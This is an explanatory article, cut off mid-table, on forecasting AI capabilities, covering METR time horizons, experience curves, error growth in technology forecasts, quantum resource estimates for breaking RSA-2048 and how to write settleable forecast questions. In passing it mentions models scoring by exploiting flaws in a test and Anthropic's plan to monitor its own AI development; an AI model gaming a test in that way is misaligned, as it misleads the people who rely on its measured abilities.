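# Capability forecasting: predicting which tasks AI systems will be able to do, and when

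## What a capability forecast claims

Capability forecasting is the attempt to predict which tasks artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. A capability forecast gives the probability that a system will complete a defined kind of task, at a defined level of reliability, by a stated date. Forecasters draw on test results, growth in the computing power used for AI, and expert judgement. Most of their work now concerns large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) and the software agents that developers build from them.

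For a long time, the limits of AI changed so slowly that few people needed capability forecasts. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) gives the example of Winograd schemas, short puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", where the reader must say what is too big. In 2016 the best programs barely beat guessing. By 2019 the best scores had reached 90%, though some suspected the programs were exploiting quirks in the data, and in 2022 a language model passed the human score on a harder replacement set. A list of tasks AI cannot do now becomes outdated quickly, and anyone planning around such a list wants to know how soon that will happen.

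### One forecast and its parts

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests leading AI models, published a forecast about software engineering. She used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best model measured by then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take an engineer about five hours. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, meaning she thought a higher or lower result equally likely. She gave a one-in-five chance to a result below about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) and the same chance to one above about 40 hours (her 80th percentile).

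The *task* here is narrower than "software engineering". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, all self-contained and with success criteria that a program can check. METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours; someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A task must also be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

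The *system* is the best model METR has measured, which may not be the best in existence. METR tests public models when its staff have time, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it has no figure for.

The *reliability* is 50% across tasks, but the success rate on any single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore not have turned failure into success on many of these tasks. This 50% describes a model's performance, unlike the even odds in Cotra's median, which express Cotra's uncertainty about a future measurement.

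The *resources* are the tools, computing time and number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that the test allows. Cotra's forecast adopts the ones METR uses in practice. The *date*, the end of 2026, is ambiguous because METR needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation and sometimes publishes long after it starts. A model released in December might therefore count only if the deadline applies to the model's release rather than to the publication of its result.

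The last part of the forecast is the *probability*, which in this case soon looked wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after its predecessor, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, with ten months still to run, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. The pace gave her reason to, but the measurement was very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covered her entire range of 15 to 40 hours.

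The same parts apply to a longer question, which is a useful running example. When will a publicly available model complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours? According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR calculated in 2025 that a model would complete half of such tasks sometime between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend continued. This calculation gives a task, a reliability and a range of dates, but no probability, because it assumes the trend continues. A forecaster must still say how likely that is.

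### Three jobs that share the name

Sometimes "forecasting" means predicting how an existing system will do on a task that nobody has yet given it. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes one method, which is to train a separate model, called an "assessor", on past test results. The assessor estimates the probability of success from a profile of the system and a description of the task. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, attempted a harder kind of prediction. They collected 2,290 descriptions of tests on which GPT-4 or GPT-4o already had a published score, removed the names and results, and asked other models to guess each score on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5's guesses were off by about 15 points on average, compared with 21 to 23 for guessing the overall average every time and nearly 20 for seven doctoral students on a small sample. An error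 of 15 points is too large for most planning, but GPT-5 was more useful at guessing which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder.

A developer about to spend heavily on a training run also needs to predict the score of a model that does not exist yet and so cannot be tested. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes predictions of this sort for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields. GPT-5.4, the most optimistic of the models consulted, predicted that scores would rise by October 2027 from 56.8% to 74% without tools, and from 64.7% to 82% with them. The eight-point difference between the two predictions comes only from access to tools, so a forecast that doesn't specify the model's resources is incomplete.

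A third job, which includes forecasting the month-long software task, is predicting when *any* system will reach a capability. The forecaster doesn't have to guess which company will get there, but has to allow for training methods that nobody has invented. It is easy to confuse this question with when a system will be deployed or when it might transform society. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the three in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

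### From training to a test score

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a computer feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

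Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that by October 2025 the makers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to about 25% within that year. Such gains came largely without bigger training runs, so a forecaster who tracked only the size of those runs would have missed them.

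Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, favour the same kind of task. Scores may therefore rise faster than ability at work that calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), presents METR's newer evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these included open-ended tasks such as designing evaluations for METR staff, who found none of the models' designs useful, and scoring philosophical arguments, which models did less well than people.

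A trained model on its own only turns text into more text. To work on a five-hour programming task, it needs a harness, the software that carries out its commands, returns the results, records earlier steps and allows repeated attempts. METR's staff first try a new model on a small practice set of tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six independent times on each task in a separate test set, around a thousand runs in all. Each run has an inference budget, which limits its tokens and time. Afterwards, reviewers check whether the budget was large enough and whether the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

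### What a system can do and what it usually does

This preparation matters because "capability" means what a system can do when properly set up and given stated resources. A poorly built harness or a small budget makes a system look weaker than it is, while a test flaw that the system exploits makes it look stronger. Neither result measures how well the system performs in ordinary use, where tasks are not chosen for their clarity.

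OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update of November 2026, estimates how often agents in ordinary use at the company finished research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These rates are low compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours at 50% success for a model released in February. They don't refute that estimate, because the tasks differ and a clean test leaves out the vague requests and broken tools that lower success in the office. But an employer who took METR's estimate as a description of the working day would have expected far too much.

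### Logarithmic scale, doubling time, logistic curve

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal differences, so 1, 10 and 100 hours are evenly spaced. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last is 1,440 times the first, so on an ordinary chart that fits all five, the early models would be too close to zero to tell apart. A logarithmic chart makes them all legible and shows steady exponential growth as a straight line. It also makes clear that Cotra was roughly as unsure in one direction as in the other. Her range extends 9 hours below the median and 16 above, but the ratios are similar, since 24 is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is about 1.7 times 24.

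The doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity becomes twice as large. If a horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*).

Five doublings from five hours give 160 hours, almost a working month. That takes 35 months at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, and 20 months at the four-month figure in Newsroom America's account. The yearly growth factors are about 3.3 and 8. Even a small disagreement over the doubling time therefore moves the date a long way. Large disagreements over the starting point move it less than one might expect, because even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, as Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

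The logistic curve connects the difficulty of a task with the probability of success. It is S-shaped: close to 100% for very easy tasks, close to zero for very hard ones, and steepest in between. METR fits one for each model, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* supplies two points for a real model: 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% at 27 minutes. These fix *k* at about 0.58, and the rest of the curve follows.

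| Length of task for a person | Probability of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% |
| 167 hours | 11% |

With this value of *k*, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. The curve is shallow, so one model can have a horizon of nearly five hours at one success rate and under half an hour at another. The last two rows only illustrate the formula, since METR has too few tasks of those lengths to check them.

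The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models may have moved through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly partly because human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI.

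### Who relies on these forecasts

Developers use capability forecasts to time their safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. It plans to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development by then. These measures take time to build, so the company needs to forecast when it will reach the threshold. Even the current rate of progress is hard to measure. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that progress by October 2026 was about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share.

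Governments face a similar problem with less information. Karnofsky worries that a risk may be impossible to observe today and serious soon afterwards, leaving little time to legislate. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials agree in advance on observable triggers for revising their plans, such as an AI system completing multiweek software projects on its own. The month-long task would meet that description. Investors watch the same evidence. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart as an obsession among Wall Street investors and likens its exponential curve to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about the density of computer chips.

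A capability forecast only partly answers employers' question of when they can hand work over to AI. When Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours on METR's tests in May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade firms to give up control. If half the results are wrong, a firm has to check every one and may save very little.

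## How forecasting capabilities differs from forecasting chips and quantum computers

Forecasters of AI capabilities took most of their methods from technology forecasting, the older practice of predicting a technology's physical performance, cost or spread. Researchers have tested some of those methods on decades of data, so there is good evidence of how large the errors become. That evidence applies only partly to AI, because it comes from measures such as the price of a transistor, while a capability forecast predicts what a system can do.

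### Trends and experience curves

The simplest method is to assume that a past rate of improvement will continue. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more loosely, for any steady exponential change over time. Applied to cost, it is

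*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × e^(*μt*),

where *p*₀ is the cost at the start, *t* the number of years and *μ* the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls.

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed a different explanation in 1936. He found that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as a factory made more of them. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units made so far:

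*c*(*x*) = *c*₁ × *x*^(−*w*).

Here *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *x* is cumulative production and *w* sets how quickly experience lowers the cost. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% between the 1,000th unit and the 2,000th, and by another 20% by the 4,000th. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at gains from better manufacturing of a fixed design, not at gains from new designs.

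If Moore's law is right, a technology's cost falls over time regardless of what anyone does. Wright's law implies that a government can make the technology cheaper by buying more of it. But to predict when the technology will reach a given cost, a forecaster using Wright's law must first predict production.

### Roadmaps and expert panels

From the 1990s until 2016, chip makers and their suppliers published a joint roadmap for semiconductors. It listed the component sizes needed for future generations of chips, the expected dates, and the steps that still lacked a workable manufacturing process.

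A roadmap of this kind can help bring about what it predicts. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, wafers and design software, which come from different companies and take years to develop. No supplier wants to spend early and then wait for the others. A shared date reduces that risk, and a company that expects its rivals to meet the date has a strong reason to meet it too. Moore's law therefore lasted as long as it did partly because companies coordinated. Coordination couldn't overcome every physical limit, though. The roadmap had projected that processor clock speeds would keep rising, but they levelled off in the mid-2000s because the chips ran too hot.

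Where there is no trend to extend, forecasters can ask experts. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, an organiser questions each expert separately, shows the group everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, and then asks again. Anonymity makes it harder for one senior person to sway the rest, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the example of American nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond would still use expert opinion, alongside a statistical method whose past errors are known.

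### Testing the laws on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. Their data covered 10 to 39 years of annual costs and production for each technology. To backtest the laws, they took each past year in turn, fitted every law to only the earlier data, forecast the later costs and measured the errors.

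Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law based on annual production, which captures economies of scale but not accumulated experience, did worse at short-range forecasts. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. When a data series is short, an extra variable can easily fit noise.

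Under every law, errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using Moore's law and data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

The economist Devendra Sahal had already suggested why two laws with such different explanations could do almost equally well. If cumulative production also grows exponentially, at a yearly rate *g*, then every year adds the same amount to the logarithm of production. A steady fall in cost per year is then also a steady fall per doubling of production, with *w* = −*μ*/*g*. For example, a cost that falls at a rate of 0.10 while production grows at 0.30 gives a *w* of 0.33. When Nagy and colleagues calculated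 *w* this way for each technology, the results closely matched their direct measurements. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

These data therefore can't show whether time or production drives the improvement. Separating the two would require data on technologies whose production stalled, which are rare in the records. AI forecasters have the same problem, because training compute has grown roughly exponentially while AI systems have improved. A trend in capability over time may fit very well without showing what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

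### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond studied how far a forecast from Moore's law is likely to miss. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, dropping 13 that included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. This selection makes the forecasts look somewhat more reliable than they would have been at the time, since nobody in 1960 knew that nuclear electricity would not show a clear fall in cost.

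They treated the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*),

where *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In this model shocks last. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. An ordinary trend line assumes instead that the price will return to the line.

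To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and extended the average change over the past *m* years. Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and each adds *K*² to the variance of the error, which makes *K*²*τ* in total. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only *m* noisy changes, so the estimate itself has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by *τ*, and squaring this gives *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together,

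variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The two parts are equal when *τ* equals *m*. If a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, a wrong slope is a larger source of expected error than future shocks.

For example, a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of the price, with an average of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. The median forecast for 2023 was therefore 0.82 × e^(−1), or about $0.30. The variance of the logarithm is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or about 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. One standard deviation therefore means multiplying or dividing the price by e^0.54, about 1.7. This gives roughly a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.18 and $0.52.

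With only five yearly changes and the same *K*, the bracket would be 30 instead of 13, and the range would widen to between $0.13 and $0.69. This range is still too narrow, because five changes are too few to estimate *K* well.

Farmer and Lafond then checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction, so they cancelled out less often than independent shocks would. A version of the model that allows for this matched the real errors well. It widens the range in the solar example to between $0.15 and $0.62. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

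Technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year with a *K* of 0.02, the cost of a transistor by about 39% with a *K* of 0.24, and the cost of sequencing DNA by about 57% with a *K* of 0.83. If measures of AI follow the same pattern, forecasts of a measure that doubles every few months need very wide margins of error.

All of these forecasts are about the cost of a unit. A forecaster in 1975 could have predicted the price of a transistor in 1995 fairly well without knowing what people would do with cheap transistors.

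### Breaking RSA-2048

Quantum computing lies between chips and AI. Forecasters often ask when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. RSA-2048 relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the best attack with an ordinary computer would take about 2^112 operations. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer find the factors efficiently.

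Forecasting when a quantum computer will factor a large number resembles capability forecasting, because both concern what a machine will be able to do. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors. The difference is that researchers can calculate beforehand how large a quantum computer the task needs.

They begin by writing out the algorithm as a circuit, which gives the number of logical qubits (error-free units of quantum information) and of Toffoli gates, which are among the most resource-intensive operations. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) writes this part of the calculation in a form that proof-checking software can verify. It starts from a circuit with about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates per run. Each factoring attempt fails at most half the time, so three independent attempts would all fail at most one time in eight.

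Real qubits make errors, so researchers next choose an error-correcting code, which spreads each logical qubit over many physical ones. The surface code, the most widely used type, needs 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits for each logical one, where *d* sets the level of protection (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture*). A *d* of 25 requires 1,249 physical qubits per logical qubit. Researchers then add the qubits that move data and prepare special states for the gates, and calculate the running time from the speed of the hardware.

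The estimates have changed a great deal. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated the resources needed on a flat grid of superconducting qubits. Gidney, who works at Google, revised the figure in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025). Webster and colleagues, at the start-up Iceberg Quantum, published a lower estimate in February 2026. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Alice & Bob, published *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that October. Alice & Bob develops cat qubits, which have built-in protection against one of the two main kinds of error.

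| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links between neighbours only, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | The same error rate, with links between distant qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit-flips |

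Only the estimates of 2019 and 2025 are directly comparable, because Gidney kept the hardware assumptions the same. The twentyfold fall between them came entirely from theory. The 2019 method stored whole 2,048-bit numbers in the machine, while the 2025 method works with remainders after division by many small primes and keeps only the leading digits of the result. This cuts the number of logical qubits from about 6,190 to about 1,400. Three other researchers had published the basic idea in 2024, but their version needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced that by a factor of more than 100, and also found more efficient ways to store idle qubits and prepare special states.

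Part of the fall in the number of qubits came from allowing a longer run, up to a week instead of eight hours. The number also depends on the speed of the hardware. Webster and colleagues calculate that their design, on hardware a thousand times slower with the same error rate, would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. A forecast that gives only a number of qubits is therefore incomplete, as is an AI forecast that leaves out the inference budget.

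The lowest estimates depend on hardware that nobody has built. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, object that the Pinnacle design links each qubit to ten others and uses codes that have no efficient decoders yet. For the related task of breaking elliptic-curve encryption, they think a simpler machine with half a million qubits is probably easier to build. Most of them work at Google, which makes the simpler kind, but their objection is specific enough to check. The figure of 22,593 assumes that a cat qubit goes about 100 years between bit-flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval is only about an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues put the requirement at about 45,000. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists an even lower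 estimate from Caltech, as few as 10,000 qubits made from single atoms.

The circuits are also still improving. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes circuits designed with the help of a language model. Its best circuit uses about 63% fewer Toffoli gates than the lowest count in a competing set of estimates from the same year, but needs 2,919 logical qubits instead of 1,806.

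So a forecaster has to predict how the qubit requirement will change as well as how the machines will improve. If the number of usable qubits doubles every two years, a twentyfold cut in the requirement brings the date forward by more than eight years, even if hardware progress doesn't speed up. Anyone who treats the latest estimate as fixed will probably predict too late a date, because each estimate describes a machine that would be large enough if its assumptions hold, and none proves that a smaller one would fail. Babbush and colleagues note that the requirement can't keep falling indefinitely, but they don't know where it will stop.

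They have also made future estimates harder to examine. For elliptic curves, they published the size of their circuits and a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist, but withheld the circuits because an attacker could use them. An independent group published a construction with comparable resource requirements three months later.

### AI's inputs and its spread

Many forecasts about AI are really technology forecasts. Some predict inputs, such as the computing power in data centres or the number of operations per dollar. Others predict AI's spread, such as the price of using a model or the share of firms that pay for one. The methods used to forecast solar panels apply to these fairly directly, because the quantities have ordinary units and some have long records.

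Even so, some units stay more comparable over time than others. An arithmetic operation at a given precision is much the same in 2026 as in 2016. A million tokens from a new model may be worth far more than a million from an old one, so a falling price per token understates the improvement. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with television sets, whose quality rose while their price fell. Correcting for quality in AI means comparing models with equal abilities, which brings back the problem of measuring capability.

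The spread of a technology is harder to extrapolate than its cost. Farmer and Lafond found that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. Their rough extrapolation had solar power supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, but its actual share is far below that. At the time, an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Adoption also has a ceiling of 100% of firms.

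Capabilities can't be forecast from inputs alone. Scaling laws are fitted equations that relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute, but they don't predict which tasks a model will complete at a given level of error. New training methods can also raise capability without a matching rise in inputs, as reinforcement learning did in 2025. A perfect forecast of training compute in 2029 would only narrow the range of dates when AI systems could complete the month-long software task.

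### Do capabilities lack a unit and a requirement?

AI capabilities are often said to be hard to forecast because they have no natural unit and because nobody can derive what a system needs in order to reach them. The first reason is only partly right, because other technologies have imperfect units too. A modern transistor is a very different object from an early one, and, as Nagy and colleagues point out, no single number describes the performance of a computer, which has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price. They used cost per unit anyway and found trends that helped with prediction.

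METR's time horizon is a crude unit of a similar kind. Hours of skilled human work mean something outside the test, and forecasters can calculate a doubling time from them. But Fithian found that equal steps in human time aren't always equal steps for an AI system. The result also depends on which tasks the testers chose, so a 12-hour horizon on one set of tasks could be a 3-hour horizon on another. A dollar, by contrast, has the same value whichever solar panels a researcher samples. Forecasters therefore can't be sure that units of capability hold steady over the range they want to predict.

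The claim about requirements is much stronger, because nobody can calculate how much training compute, data or memory a model needs to do software tasks that take a person 167 hours. Some forecasters have used the human brain as a guide, estimating how much computation it performs in a lifetime or how much evolution needed to produce it. These estimates are analogies, and they don't show that a machine would need the same amount of computation or that this amount would be enough.

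A partial exception is that once a model completes a kind of task, we know its training compute was enough, at least with that developer's methods. This helps predict when other developers will catch up, although the amount needed can fall as methods improve, like the estimates of what it takes to break RSA-2048. The figure comes too late to help predict the first success.

The lack of a derived requirement also makes it hard to choose good milestones. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller code-breaking problem as a step towards RSA-2048. On their design it would need 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. They chose it because it uses every component of the full attack, while factoring very small numbers does not. A machine that solved it would show that the components work together. There is no such list of components for month-long software projects. A model that handles week-long tasks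 may already be able to handle month-long ones, or it may lack an ability that only matters in longer work, such as noticing in the third week that the original plan was wrong.

Capability forecasters therefore rely mostly on trends, and their trends are short. METR's time-horizon series starts with models from 2019. If time horizons behaved like the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, misestimating the trend's slope would add more error to any forecast beyond about 2033 than all future shocks combined.

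| | Semiconductors | Quantum computing | AI inputs and spread | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Transistors per chip; cost per transistor | Physical qubits of a stated quality and speed | Operations, dollars, share of firms | Test scores; hours of human work |
| Driver | Investment, manufacturing experience, shared roadmaps | Hardware, error correction, better algorithms | Spending, chip supply, electricity, demand | Compute, data, training methods, harnesses |
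| Known threshold | Engineering targets; physical limits | Calculable for a given task, but falling | Budgets and power supply; 100% for adoption | Chosen by the forecaster, with no known requirement |
| Length of record | About 60 years | About 15 years of detailed estimates for RSA-2048 | Decades for computing costs; a few years for token prices | About 7 years for time horizons; often less for one benchmark |
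| Typical failure | Extending a trend past a physical limit | Treating the requirement as fixed, or all qubits as equal | Missing a bottleneck or a change in quality | Assuming that a score or trend holds for longer or different work |

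## Writing a question that can be settled

The claim that "AI will be able to do a month of software work" can't be settled, because two people could watch the same model and disagree about whether it had come true. To become a forecast question, the claim needs a resolution rule, which is the test someone will later use to judge the answer. The rule must specify the tasks, the eligible systems, the harness, the inference budget, the human help allowed, what counts as success, how often the system must succeed, the date and the source of the result. It also needs a plan in case that source stops measuring.

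In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) explains why the rule needs so much detail. He writes a benchmark score as a function of the model's ability, the benchmark version, how the tester runs the model, the budget, the judge and the date, plus an error. If the rule leaves any of these besides ability open, the score can cross the threshold even if the model hasn't changed.

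### Tasks and eligible systems

"Software tasks" could mean fixing bugs in well-tested public code or building a product for a client whose requirements keep changing. Naming a suite of tasks removes most of the doubt, although any defects in the suite then affect the question too. The rule should also give the suite's version. Costa compared the results of seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon suite. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. With only seven systems the estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 2.6), but a question that named only "METR's time horizon" would have changed meaning if the new version came out before the question was settled.

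"Publicly available" also needs a definition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to open it to subscribers over the following days. Other models stay with selected partners for much longer. Testers may also receive a version that differs from the product. For example, OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version of it.

### One model, two scores

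ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on the day the model launched in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort.

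| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

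Consider the question "Will a model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" Astra's results would settle it as "yes" under one harness and leave it open under the other. Naming the official leaderboard as the source wouldn't help, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum, so the harness mattered more than the reasoning effort.

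Leaving out the harness has misled readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on the same harness is still very large, but part of the gap in the popular comparison came from the software around the model. OpenAI had already reported in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, that retaining the reasoning and compressing the conversation had tripled its results.

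The choice of harness depends on the purpose of the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. The Provider Adapter is better for forecasting what AI systems *can* do, while a fixed harness is safer for forecasting how quickly models improve.

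### The inference budget

A larger token budget helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, all with the same simple harness. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, had the model summarise its earlier work when the conversation grew too long, and let it submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those runs it was told after every submission whether the answer was right. They compared scores at the full budget with scores at the budget that published evaluations typically use.

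| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
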